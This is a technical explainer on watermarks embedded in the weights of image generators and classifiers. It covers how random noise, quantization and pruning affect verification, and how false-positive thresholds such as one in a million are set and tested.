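# How random and adversarial changes to model weights affect watermark verification

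## Watermarks in model weights and how changes to weights are measured

A model watermark is a hidden property that an owner trains into a machine-learning model to show later that another model derives from it. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Copying them takes minutes, whereas training requires expensive hardware, data and expertise. *RoMa* (Xie, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes watermarking as common practice for protecting the intellectual property in pre-trained image generators.

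Developers put the watermark in the weights because anyone who holds a copy of the model controls the code that runs it. A service can stamp a mark on each picture after generating it, but someone who runs the model on their own hardware can skip that step. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to schemes that keep the watermark in a detachable part of the generator, such as the decoder that turns an internal representation into pixels. The holder can replace that part with one without the watermark.

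Watermark verification involves an owner, someone who holds a copy of the weights, and a verifier. The holder may have stolen the weights, and *SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists malware, insiders and industrial espionage as routes to an unauthorised copy. The holder may also have downloaded an openly released model and ignored its licence. A holder can damage the watermark without knowing about it, because adapting the model to a new task also changes the weights. In *SleeperMark*, the owner acts as verifier by sending prompts to a suspect service and examining the images it returns. Qi and colleagues give the role to a trusted authority, which obtains the suspect weights (through a lawful request, for instance) and runs the test without disclosing the owner's secrets.

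In black-box verification the tester sees only the model's outputs, while in white-box verification the tester has the weights. According to *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022), the earliest neural-network watermarks wrote a signature into the weights, so only white-box inspection could find it. Later schemes trained the model to give agreed answers to secret inputs, which a tester can check with only query access. Bansal and colleagues' scheme also embeds its mark through training on secret inputs, but its strongest test needs the weights because the verifier adds noise to several copies of them before scoring.

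Either way, the verifier needs a key, which is the private information the test depends on. The key may be a set of trigger inputs, a message, a decoder or a private classifier.

### The life of one watermark

SleeperMark, a scheme by Wang and colleagues, embeds a watermark in Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public model that generates images from text prompts. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. A network called a UNet removes the noise, working on a compressed version of the image called the latent.

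Embedding takes two stages. In the first, the owner trains an encoder and a decoder together on 10,000 photographs. The encoder turns a 48-bit message into a faint pattern to add to an image's latent, and the decoder recovers the message from the finished image. The pattern is the same for every image because a diffusion model learns a consistent pattern more easily than a varying one.

In the second stage, the owner fine-tunes part of the UNet on 10,000 prompts and images generated from them. When a prompt begins with the trigger, a rare string of characters, the training target for the late denoising steps is the original model's prediction plus the secret pattern. The target is the original prediction alone in the early steps, and in all steps for prompts without the trigger. Wang and colleagues designed this split so that the model would tie the pattern to the trigger rather than to the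 subject of the picture. They hoped the watermark would then remain intact when the model learned new subjects.

The owner then releases the model, or loses control of it, and keeps the trigger, the message and the decoder as the key. Someone with a copy then modifies it. In one test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 1,200 cartoon images so that it picked up the cartoon style. People with a copy may also compress the weights to save memory, or deliberately alter them to defeat watermark verification.

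In the last step, verification, the verifier puts the trigger in front of ordinary prompts, runs the decoder on each resulting image and counts how many of the 48 bits match the message. An unrelated model should match about half of them by chance. The number of matches needed to claim ownership depends on the false-positive rate the verifier will tolerate.

### What the verifier tests for

A bit string is only one possible signal. For classifiers, which assign an image to one of a fixed set of categories, the usual signal is the share of agreed answers on a trigger set. Gan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, wrote the word "TEST" across training images and labelled them all "airplane", whatever they showed. They replaced 1 per cent of the training data in this way. Training then minimises a sum of two losses:

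L(θ, D_c) + α · L(θ, D_w)

Here θ stands for the model weights, D_c for the clean data, D_w for the trigger images with their agreed labels, and α for the importance the owner gives the watermark. Other trigger sets use images overlaid with fixed noise, or images from an unrelated collection. The labels should be wrong or meaningless because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, any competent model would pass the test if the trigger set consisted of dogs labelled "dog".

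The other signals appear in three schemes for Stable Diffusion v1.4, which serve as the running examples from here on.

*A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes **WatermarkDM**, which fine-tunes the generator to produce one preset image, such as a QR code, when the prompt is a meaningless trigger word. The verifier uses the structural similarity index (SSIM) to measure how closely the output resembles that image.

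**SleeperMark** hides a 48-bit message in otherwise ordinary pictures when a trigger precedes the prompt. The verifier can decode the message without access to the weights.

**Cert-LAS**, the scheme of Qi and colleagues, shifts the scores that a private classifier gives to the generator's images for everyday prompts, such as "a photo of a cat", instead of using a trigger. The verifier compares those scores with the scores for an unwatermarked reference generator. In the full version of the test, the verifier also adds noise to the weights of both generators.

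The classifier in Cert-LAS is itself a diffusion model, by default a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4. To classify an image x, the verifier adds noise to it and runs the frozen model to predict that noise, once with the prompt for "cat" and once with the prompt for "dog". The average squared error of the prediction under prompt y is an energy E(x, y), and the score follows from it:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Σ exp(−E(x, y′)), where the sum runs over all the prompts.

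A smaller error means a higher score. During embedding, the owner trains the generator so that its cat pictures score 0.45 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog", though they still look like cats to a person. The shift in a single image can be very small, around 0.5001 against 0.4999, but the test works because the shifts are consistently in the same direction.

Qi and colleagues dropped the trigger because triggers are easy to notice. When they used the language model GPT-2 to score prompts for out-of-place words, WatermarkDM and SleeperMark both scored above 95 per cent on a suspicion scale, while Cert-LAS scored 12.5 per cent. However, the full Cert-LAS test needs white-box access. A verifier who can only send prompts may still run the private classifier on the outputs, but this gives empirical evidence without a mathematical guarantee.

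The supplement to the conference version of *SleeperMark* (2025) gives a reason to expect these schemes to behave differently once the weights change. WatermarkDM learns its trigger from a single image, much as a model is taught a user's personal concept, so later learning may interfere with it. Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and it concerns fine-tuning in particular.

### Measuring a change to the weights

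To compare one modification with another, researchers write all the weights of a network as a single long vector θ with d entries. A modification adds a second vector δ of the same length, the perturbation, and the modified model has weights θ + δ. The usual measure of its size is the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance in d dimensions:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

A change can also be measured by how far each weight moves. If every entry of δ is either +s or −s, each weight moves by s and the L2 norm is s · √d. The same formula holds almost exactly for Gaussian noise with standard deviation s when d is large. For any other perturbation, dividing the L2 norm by √d gives a typical (root-mean-square) change per weight.

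The factor √d is easy to underestimate. Qi and colleagues perturbed SleeperMark along a vector of random signs and saw a noticeable drop in detection at a magnitude of 0.009, so each weight moved up or down by 0.009. The UNet of Stable Diffusion v1.4 has, by the usual count, about 860 million weights. The square root of 860 million is about 29,300, and therefore

‖δ‖₂ ≈ 0.009 × 29,300 ≈ 264.

The result does not depend much on the exact count, since a count 10 per cent higher would raise the norm by only about 5 per cent.

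In the same paper, Qi and colleagues also test the schemes against deliberate changes with L2 budgets from 0.2 to 0.8. Spread evenly over the UNet, a change with an L2 norm of 0.8 moves each weight by about 0.000027, some 330 times less than the random change of 0.009. The same budget would also allow a change of 0.8 to a single weight. An L2 budget limits the total change but not how it is distributed, whereas a per-weight limit caps the change to each weight and lets the total grow with the size of the network.

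A missing unit can therefore change a conclusion. Qi and colleagues use a random change of magnitude 0.009 and report that an adversarial change of magnitude 0.0003 already degrades SleeperMark significantly, but they do not state the norm of the adversarial direction. If 0.0003 is a per-weight size, the adversarial change has an L2 norm of about 8.8, and the random change is 30 times larger. If the direction has an L2 norm of 1, the adversarial change has a norm of 0.0003, and the ratio is about 880,000. The first reading is more plausible because SleeperMark still passes almost every time in their test at an L2 budget of 0.2, which is far larger than 0.0003, but the paper does not give enough information to be certain.

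Even a correct L2 norm means little across different networks, because some have more or larger weights than others. Gan and colleagues therefore use the relative distance,

‖θ − θ_w‖₂ / ‖θ_w‖₂,

where θ_w is the original watermarked model and θ the modified one. A relative distance of 0.02, the budget they use in training on small images, means a perturbation 2 per cent as long as the weight vector itself. Turning the 264 above into a relative distance requires the norm of the original weights. If that norm were 1,000 (a made-up figure), the relative distance would be 0.264.

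Cert-LAS measures changes to weights in another unit, dividing the change in each layer by the noise level that the scheme assigns to that layer. Its certified radius, the distance within which Qi and colleagues prove that verification succeeds under stated assumptions, is expressed in this unit. If every layer had a noise level of 0.01, a radius of 1 would equal an L2 norm of 0.01. The actual levels vary, so a radius of 1 allows larger changes in some layers than in others, and no single factor converts it to an L2 norm.

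### Why detection needs a fidelity score beside it

Removing a watermark matters only if the model still does its ordinary job. Anyone can remove a watermark by overwriting the weights with random numbers, but the resulting model is useless, so the owner has lost nothing worth protecting. Gan and colleagues therefore report accuracy on clean images next to the success rate of the watermark. They are concerned with models that have a low watermark success rate and high accuracy on clean images.

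Researchers use several metrics to measure the fidelity of image generators. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better). The CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts (higher is better). DreamSim estimates how different two images look to a person. Researchers use it to compare images that the watermarked and original models generate under identical settings, so a low value means that the watermark changed the images' appearance little.

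The same measures show what embedding costs before anyone tampers with the model. Qi and colleagues obtained these values from 50,000 images per model:

| Model | FID | CLIP score | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, no watermark | 25.23 | 31.22 | – |
| WatermarkDM | 26.27 | 30.86 | 0.164 |
| SleeperMark | 25.85 | 31.21 | 0.120 |
| Cert-LAS | 25.91 | 31.13 | 0.111 |

All three losses in quality are modest here. Wang and colleagues found a larger one for WatermarkDM using 30,000 images, with an FID of 19.07 against 16.24 for the unmarked model. The same unmarked model scores 16.24 in one paper and 25.23 in the other, so FID values should be compared only within one set-up. The loss in quality also depends on tuning. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the fine-tuned weights close to the original ones. Without it, the model gradually lost the ability to make detailed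 pictures. When the penalty was too strong, the trigger produced only a meaningless imitation of the QR code.

Interpreting a failed verification test on a modified model requires measuring the model's fidelity too. Qi and colleagues compressed a Cert-LAS model in several ways, and the verification success rate fell markedly only when they stored the weights at 4-bit precision. At that precision, DreamSim had risen well above its starting value, and they judged the model no longer practically usable. Their comparison of random and adversarial changes plots detection but not fidelity. Changing every weight by 0.009 may have damaged SleeperMark's pictures as badly as its message, so the plot doesn't show whether the model lost only its watermark or stopped working.

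## How a verifier decides at a false-positive rate of one in a million

Verification is a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the suspect model does not derive from the owner's watermarked model. The verifier computes a score from the suspect model's outputs, such as the number of matching bits, and compares it with a threshold chosen in advance. If the score reaches the threshold, the verifier rejects the null hypothesis and declares that the model carries the watermark.

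A false positive (Type I error) occurs when the verifier declares a watermark in a model that has none, and a false negative (Type II error) occurs when it misses a watermark. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common. A detection rate means little by itself, because a verifier with a threshold of zero would flag every model, watermarked or not. Researchers therefore set a maximum false-positive rate (FPR), find the lowest threshold that keeps the rate within that limit, and report the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of watermarked cases the verifier detects at that threshold.

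For watermarked image generators, the maximum FPR is often 10⁻⁶, or one false alarm in a million. Qi and colleagues use this value, as do *AquaLoRA* (2024) and *OptMark* (2025), which describe two other watermarks for Stable Diffusion. But *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) reports the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent, which is ten thousand times higher.

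One reason for such a strict limit is the harm a false accusation can do. Qi and colleagues note that watermark detection often comes before legal proceedings, so they consider provable limits on false positives essential for the evidence to be admitted in court. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) mention that detectors of AI-written text have led to false accusations of plagiarism.

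The other reason is that most models an owner might test are not copies. Suppose an owner screens 100,000 models, ten of which are copies. At an FPR of 1 per cent, the test would wrongly flag about 1,000 models, so about 99 per cent of the owner's accusations would be wrong even if the test caught all ten copies. At an FPR of 10⁻⁶, the expected number of false accusations is 0.1. The probability that a given accusation is wrong therefore differs from the FPR, because it also depends on how many models that are not copies the owner tests.

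### The threshold for a 48-bit message

To set the threshold for SleeperMark's 48-bit message, the verifier assumes that the bits decoded from an unmarked image behave like 48 tosses of a fair coin, so that each matches the owner's bit with probability 1/2, independently of the others. If M is the number of matches, the probability of reaching a threshold k by chance is

FPR(k) = P(M ≥ k) = Σ C(48, i) / 2⁴⁸, summed over i from k to 48.

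Here C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits match, and 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) is the number of equally likely outcomes. Of these outcomes, 87,825,941 have at least 41 matches, and therefore

FPR(41) = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷.

A threshold of 40 would admit another 377,348,994 outcomes and raise the FPR to about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, which is over the limit, so the threshold is 41. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses the same threshold for a 48-bit watermark embedded in a generator's decoder.

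Moving the threshold by one bit changes the FPR by a factor of about five, so it matters whether the rule flags an image whose number of matches equals the threshold. Fernandez and colleagues flag an image when the number of matches is at least the threshold, but their formula for the FPR counts only numbers above it. Their threshold of 41 fits the "at least" rule. Someone who applied the formula literally would get a threshold of 40 and, by flagging images with exactly 40 matches, exceed the intended rate.

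The length of the message limits how strict the test can be. Even a perfect match of 16 bits happens by chance with probability 2⁻¹⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. A message needs at least 20 bits to reach a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁶. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) therefore could not apply this test at that rate to the 16-bit audio watermarks in its benchmark.

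The threshold also rises with the number of messages checked. An owner may give each customer a copy with a different message and compare a suspect image with every message. With 1,000 messages there are 1,000 chances of a false match, so the FPR for each comparison must be about 1,000 times lower. Fernandez and colleagues raise the threshold to 44 in this case.

### Why the detection rate drops suddenly

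Changes to the weights can lower the bit accuracy p, the share of message bits that the decoder recovers correctly. If errors affect the bits independently, the TPR of the 48-bit test is

TPR(p) = Σ C(48, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)⁴⁸⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 41 to 48.

The table below applies this formula at two false-positive rates. At an FPR of 1 per cent the threshold is only 33 matches.

| Bit accuracy | Average matches out of 48 | TPR at FPR 10⁻⁶ (at least 41) | TPR at FPR 1% (at least 33) |
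|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45.6 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 90% | 43.2 | 0.898 | 1.000 |
| 85% | 40.8 | 0.567 | 0.999 |
| 80% | 38.4 | 0.229 | 0.979 |
| 75% | 36.0 | 0.061 | 0.877 |

The average number of matches falls by 2.4 from one row to the next, but the TPR falls unevenly because each image either reaches 41 matches or fails. At a bit accuracy of 85 per cent, the count for a single image typically differs from the average by about 2.5 bits. Nearly all images therefore pass when the average is well above 41 and fail when it is well below. When the average is close to 41, a small further loss of accuracy pushes many images below the threshold.

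The TPR can drop suddenly even when the watermark weakens gradually. At 80 per cent bit accuracy, the decoder still recovers far more of the message than it would by chance, but a verifier with a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁶ detects only 23 per cent of such images. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it would detect 98 per cent. Conversely, the TPR hardly changes when accuracy falls from 100 to 95 per cent, although the watermark has lost much of its margin above the detection threshold. Reporting bit accuracy beside the TPR, as *OptMark* does, reveals both cases.

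Longer messages lower the share of bits that must match. With 256 bits the threshold is 167 matches, or 65 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for 48 bits. The share of matching bits also varies less between images, so the true-positive rate (TPR) falls more steeply as accuracy drops past the threshold. More keys raise the threshold. For a 48-bit message at 90 per cent accuracy, raising it from 41 to 44 matches cuts the TPR from 0.898 to 0.469.

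The formula assumes that errors spread evenly over images, but real errors can cluster in some of them. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested DWT-DCT-SVD, an older watermark that hides 64 bits in an existing image and needs 51 of them to match. After JPEG compression, the decoder recovered 97.4 per cent of the bits on average, leaving fewer than two errors per image. If the errors had been independent, practically every image would have passed, but about four of the 85 failed because the errors were concentrated in some images. Researchers therefore have to measure the TPR directly instead of calculating it from average bit accuracy.

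### Tests for a preset picture and for shifted scores

According to Qi and colleagues, the verifier for WatermarkDM computes a similarity score (SSIM) for clean images and picks a threshold that keeps the FPR below 10⁻⁶. It needs these measurements because WatermarkDM has no message to decode and no simple formula gives the distribution of SSIM for unmarked images.

This empirical approach avoids the coin-toss assumption but needs a lot of data. If the verifier scores 10,000 clean images and sets the threshold just above the highest score, the result shows only that false alarms are rarer than a few in ten thousand. To establish a rate of one in a million, the verifier must either score millions of images or assume how scores are distributed beyond the highest ones observed. The true rate may well be tiny, since an ordinary photograph rarely resembles a QR code, but the evidence for this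 is the gap between typical scores and the threshold.

Qi and colleagues use an exact sign test for Cert-LAS. The verifier repeatedly compares the private classifier's "cat" score for the suspect model with its score for the reference generator, and records only which is lower. If the suspect is watermarked, its score should consistently be lower. If neither model has a watermark and no other difference between them affects the scores, each comparison is again a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this one-sided under that null hypothesis, and the verifier declares a detection when the p-value is below 10⁻⁶.

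If every comparison goes in the expected direction, 20 are enough:

2⁻²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas 2⁻¹⁹ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁶.

The test also allows some disagreement, since 24 out of 25 or 74 out of 100 comparisons would pass. It ignores the size of each difference, so it can detect even tiny shifts if they are consistent. (For its mathematical guarantees, Cert-LAS relies on a paired t-test at a significance level of 5 per cent instead.)

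The same sensitivity can lead the verifier to accuse innocent models. The sign test's null hypothesis is that the two models are equally likely to score lower, which is narrower than "the suspect has no watermark". Two unmarked generators trained on different data may draw cats differently, and the private classifier may consistently give one of them lower scores. Suppose an innocent model scores lower than the reference in 60 per cent of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the verifier would accuse it about once in 400 times, some 2,500 times the stated rate. More comparisons make this error more likely, and with 1,000 the verifier would accuse it about 94 per cent of the time.

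Qi and colleagues provide some evidence on how much unmarked generators differ. They compared the watermarked model with three reference models by the share of images that the classifier assigns to the target label. The gap was 0.875 with Stable Diffusion v1.4, 0.891 with SDXL and 0.856 with Z-Image, the last two of which have other architectures. If the watermarked model's share was the same each time, the references differed by at most 0.035. This is reassuring for a test based on labels, where the watermark produces a much larger gap, but less so for the sign test, which can reject because of a small but consistent difference. A verifier could check for this by running the sign test on pairs of unmarked models and counting how often it rejects.

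### What the coin-toss assumption requires

A decoder is a neural network, and its output bits for unmarked images are not guaranteed to be fair or independent. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that the decoder of WavMark, an audio watermark, produced raw scores centred on about 0.38 instead of the expected 0.5 for 10,000 unmarked speech samples. Because of this strong bias towards 0, the theoretical FPR did not hold in practice for a message of all zeros.

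At such a low FPR, even a moderate bias in the decoder's output matters. If a 48-bit decoder outputs 0 with probability 0.6 on unmarked images and the owner's message is all zeros, the probability of 41 or more matches is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, or 400 times the calculated rate. Correlation between bits can raise the FPR by a similar amount. If the decoder's bits came in 24 identical pairs and the message repeated in the same way, the 48 bits would amount to only 24 coin tosses, and the FPR would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

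Drawing the message at random partly solves this. If the owner tosses a fair coin for each bit, independently of the suspect model, each bit matches with probability 1/2 whatever the decoder outputs. *VideoMarkBench* (2025), a benchmark of video watermarks, justifies its thresholds this way. Christ and colleagues likewise define a low FPR as a probability over the random choice of key, for any fixed content.

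However, this probability is an average over all the keys the owner might have drawn, and only one is used. Consider a faulty decoder that outputs the same 48 bits for every unmarked image. Only about three keys in ten million are close enough to that string to cause false alarms, so the average FPR is still as calculated. But an owner who drew one of those keys would get a false alarm on every unmarked image. This is very unlikely with a random key, but the owner still has good reason to test the key on unmarked images before relying on it.

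Fernandez and colleagues found that the decoder's output bits for ordinary images were strongly biased and correlated. To correct this, they ran 10,000 such images through the decoder, measured the average output and the correlations, and added a final layer to remove the bias and correlations. This brings the bits closer to unbiased and independent for images like those they used, though other kinds of image may behave differently. They also compared the theoretical false-positive rate with results from 1.4 million images and ten keys.

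*Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (2026), a theoretical paper, limits the worst false-alarm rate over all possible sources of unmarked data, because natural data vary so much between domains. For example, the average FPR on photographs can be much lower than the rate on drawings. For a claim about a particular suspect model, the relevant rate is the one for the kind of images such a model produces.

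### Measuring false alarms directly

If the true false-positive rate is q, the probability of no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᑫ. This falls to 5 per cent when nq is about 3, so a verifier who sees no false alarms in n trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Confirming that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ this way takes about three million trials without a false alarm.

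Published tests are far smaller. In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues ran watermark decoders on 85 unmarked images, each in four versions (untouched, compressed, shrunk and cropped). No image decoder with a long enough message produced a false match with the expected message. They counted this as 85 trials rather than 340 because versions of one image tend to succeed or fail together. The result shows only that the FPR is below 4.2 per cent. This limit is slightly higher than 3/n because they use a two-sided interval. By the same method, they calculate that confirming even a rate of one in a thousand would require 3,688 independent sources.

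For PixelSeal, a 256-bit image watermark, the number of matching bits closely followed the coin-toss distribution. The highest count in any comparison, including thousands with unrelated messages, was 158, below the threshold of 167. This supports the coin-toss model for ordinary scores, but the 10⁻⁶ rate depends on scores so rare that none appeared. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore treat 10⁻⁶ as a theoretical value and report the measured limit separately.

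In their tests of TrustMark, another image watermark, the false-alarm rate depended heavily on the decision rule. TrustMark's built-in detector reports a watermark whenever its error-correcting code can turn the decoded bits into a valid message, whatever that message is. Across TrustMark's four variants, this detector raised false alarms on 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of the unmarked images. The proportion reached three out of eight in one small group of images with high dynamic range. Comparing the same decoded bits with the expected message, with a threshold of 74 matching bits out of 100, produced no false alarms. A verifier who wants to prove ownership already knows the message and should test for it.

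These experiments concern watermarks added to finished images, audio or video. Evidence for watermarks in model weights is more limited. *LineageMark* (2026) presents a white-box scheme that lets several contributors to a language model each embed a watermark, and tests it with invalid keys. At a score threshold of 0.75, an earlier scheme called ELLMark accepted 176 of 200 invalid keys, while LineageMark accepted one. Fair coin tosses would reach 75 per cent agreement at most half the time, however short the message, so ELLMark's scores did not follow the fair-coin model. LineageMark's one false acceptance in 200 is still consistent with a true rate above 2 per cent.

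### From one image to one model

For SleeperMark and WatermarkDM, the FPR of 10⁻⁶ applies to a single image. An ownership claim is about a model, and the FPR for the model depends on how the verifier combines the results from the many images it can generate. If the verifier generated 1,000 images and claimed ownership when any one of them reached 41 matches, the FPR for the model could be as high as 1,000 × 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁴.

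A stricter rule could require at least two of 100 images to pass. If the images behave independently, a model without the watermark would satisfy this rule with a probability of only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A damaged watermark with a bit accuracy of 80 per cent would satisfy it easily, because about 23 of the 100 images would pass. The owner may therefore still be able to identify the model even when the TPR per image is low.

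The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the images pass or fail independently. All the images come from one model, and the verifier checks them with one decoder and one key, so a shared bias can make many of them pass together. According to Qi and colleagues, SleeperMark's verifier averages results over several triggered images. Averaging more images reduces errors that differ between them but does not remove a shared bias.

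*DeepTracer* (2025) describes a watermark for image classifiers and defines the FPR as the share of unmarked models that give the agreed response to more than 20 per cent of the owner's watermark samples. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, unmarked models trained with two common ways of mixing images gave that response to 0.31 and 4.50 per cent of the samples. Models carrying other, similar watermarks all stayed below 8 per cent, so none crossed the threshold. This false-positive rate is the kind that matters in an ownership dispute, but nobody could confirm a rate of 10⁻⁶ this way, because doing so would require about three million independently trained models.

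All these rates also assume an honest owner. Someone who wants to claim another developer's model can search for a key that happens to work on it, so a probability calculated for a random key no longer applies. *FIT-Print* (2025) examines such false claims, first described for watermarks, in model fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its existing behaviour without embedding anything. In its experiments, a dishonest claimant prepared test inputs that also worked on independently trained models. For all three fingerprinting methods tested, the independent models then looked about as similar to the claimant's model as real copies did, or more so.

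Asking claimants to register their keys in advance helps against those who search for a key after seeing the suspect model. It does not stop a claimant from registering inputs that will also work on other people's models. A verifier can guard against this by running the claimed key on several models known to be independent and rejecting the key if those models also pass.

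## How noise, compression and fine-tuning affect verification

Most people who change a model's weights do it for reasons other than removing a watermark. They round the weights to save memory, delete some of them to speed the model up, or train the model further on their own pictures. Adding random noise is less common, but it is the simplest change to study because it doesn't depend on the watermark, the model's task or any new data.

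### Adding random noise

To run a noise test, an evaluator takes the watermarked weights θ and draws a vector z with one random entry for each weight. The entries come from a standard normal distribution, or are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model under test then has the weights

θ′ = θ + s · z,

where s sets the size of the change. The evaluator runs the whole verification test on this model and measures its fidelity as well. They repeat both measurements with several new draws of z, then increase s and start again, until the watermark or the model fails.

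Each draw tests only one direction, so repeats matter. Even if the watermark passes on all 20 draws, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 14 per cent of random draws would defeat it. Adding the same noise to an unmarked model is also useful, because a threshold chosen on images from intact models may not give the intended false-positive rate on images from damaged ones.

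An early example is *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used small diffusion models that generate images without a prompt, so the trigger could not be a word. Instead, the verifier mixes a secret image, such as a copyright icon, into the network's input at every denoising step (80 per cent noisy picture, 20 per cent icon), which requires white-box access. A watermarked model then produces a preset picture of an apple. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the output and the apple averaged 0.998 for watermarked models trained on CIFAR-10, against 0.029 for an unmarked one.

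The verifier compares the extracted apple images with a reference batch of noisy copies of the original apple image. If the extracted images are significantly closer to the original than the noisy copies are (at the 0.01 level), the verifier declares a watermark.

Peng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of three CIFAR-10 models, each with a different kind of trigger. All three passed verification up to a standard deviation of 0.006. Beyond that, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which was below 6 without noise, rose above 100, so the models could no longer generate usable pictures. Adding random noise would therefore ruin these generators before it removed the watermark, or at about the same time.

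The significance level of 0.01 is ten thousand times more lenient than a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁶. Before any noise was added, the p-values were far smaller than either (below 10⁻³²⁴), but they measure the strength of the evidence that two averages differ, not how often unmarked models would pass, and they shrink as the verifier generates more images. Peng and colleagues also describe their null hypothesis inconsistently, once as the claim that the suspect model is stolen and once as the claim that it is not. Small p-values are evidence of theft only if the null hypothesis is that the model is not stolen.

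The 0.006 figure doesn't apply to other networks either. The noise has the same standard deviation in every layer, so it does far more relative damage to a layer with weights around 0.01 than to one with weights around 1. Damage to a few sensitive layers may have ruined the pictures while the layers that carry most of the watermark hardly changed. The random change of 0.009 that weakened SleeperMark isn't directly comparable with 0.006, because it applies to a much larger network with a different watermark.

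A noise test measures how weight changes in typical random directions affect verification. It doesn't show the effect of changes of the same length that come from compression, fine-tuning on new data, or someone trying to make verification fail.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest value on a grid. If the grid points are a distance Δ apart, no weight moves by more than Δ/2, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is about Δ/√12. For weights between −0.1 and 0.1, an 8-bit grid has 256 points and a 4-bit grid has 16, which gives these errors:

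| Precision | Distance between grid points | Typical change per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.00078 | 0.00023 |
| 4-bit | 0.0133 | 0.0038 |

Going from 8 to 4 bits makes the error 17 times larger. In this example, 4-bit rounding moves each weight by more than half of 0.006, the level at which Peng's models were about to fail. In practice, software usually reduces the error by choosing a separate grid for each small group of weights. Unlike random noise, the error depends only on the weights and the rounding method, so rounding the same model twice in the same way gives the same result.

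Peng and colleagues tested a much milder change, converting the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. The SSIM of the extracted apple changed by less than 0.0001. A small effect is expected, because 16-bit storage changes all but the tiniest weights by at most about 0.05 per cent. The relative distance is therefore at most about 0.0005, one fortieth of the limit of 0.02 that Gan and colleagues use in training.

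Qi and colleagues tested Cert-LAS with 8-bit weights, with both weights and activations (the intermediate values the network computes) at 8 bits, and with 4-bit weights. The verification success rate stayed at 1.000 under moderate compression, and verification got worse only at 4-bit precision, as described earlier.

That success rate is easier to keep high than a true-positive rate (TPR) at a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁶, because it comes from the scheme's t-test at a significance level of 5 per cent, which is 50,000 times more lenient. In the default set-up, the verifier can also claim ownership if the private classifier gives the target label to only 42.6 per cent of a model's images. The classifier gives that label to every image from the watermarked model and to 12.5 per cent of images from the reference, so the watermarked model's share could fall by half without changing the reported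 success rate. Qi and colleagues did not compress WatermarkDM or SleeperMark, so these results don't show how the three schemes rank.

### Removing weights

Pruning sets some weights to zero, so the perturbation is δᵢ = −θᵢ for each removed weight and zero for the others. This can be a very large change by the measures introduced earlier. Removing a share q of the weights at random gives a relative distance of about √q. Removing the weights with the smallest magnitudes first gives a shorter distance. The table below lists this distance for weights normally distributed around zero.

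| Share of weights removed | Relative distance, random choice | Relative distance, smallest first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.47 |

All these distances are far above 0.02. A watermark that survives pruning has therefore survived a large change to the weights, but the direction of that change was chosen to preserve the model, or at least without regard to the watermark.

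Qi and colleagues used structured pruning, which removes whole groups of weights, at 30, 50 and 70 per cent. They report that the verification success rate fell markedly at 4-bit precision, but they report no such fall from pruning. They do not give the L2 norm of the changes, and the distances in the table would not apply directly to their method.

Pruning has an even clearer effect on a watermark that the verifier reads from the weights. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, AAAI 2026) presents a white-box scheme of this kind called NeuralMark. The owner generates a random matrix as the secret key and hashes it into a 256-bit watermark, from which nobody can recover the key. The watermark also determines which weights will carry it. The owner repeats the 256 bits along the weights of a layer and selects only the weights that line up with a 1. After four rounds of this, about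 one sixteenth of the weights remain selected.

The owner then averages the remaining weights in groups and multiplies the averages by the key matrix. Each of the 256 results represents one bit, 1 if positive and 0 if negative. During training, an extra loss term pushes each result to the correct side of zero.

Scattered damage has little effect because of the averaging. Independent noise in 100 weights largely cancels out, so their average moves only a tenth as much as a single weight. Random pruning shrinks the averages but usually leaves the signs of the results unchanged. If half the weights in every group become zero, for example, each average falls to roughly half its value. Yao and colleagues randomly set increasing shares of the watermarked layer's weights to zero in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The share of matching bits stayed close to 100 per cent, while classification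 accuracy fell slightly. Averaging does not protect against a change that moves all the weights in a group in the same direction.

### Training on new data

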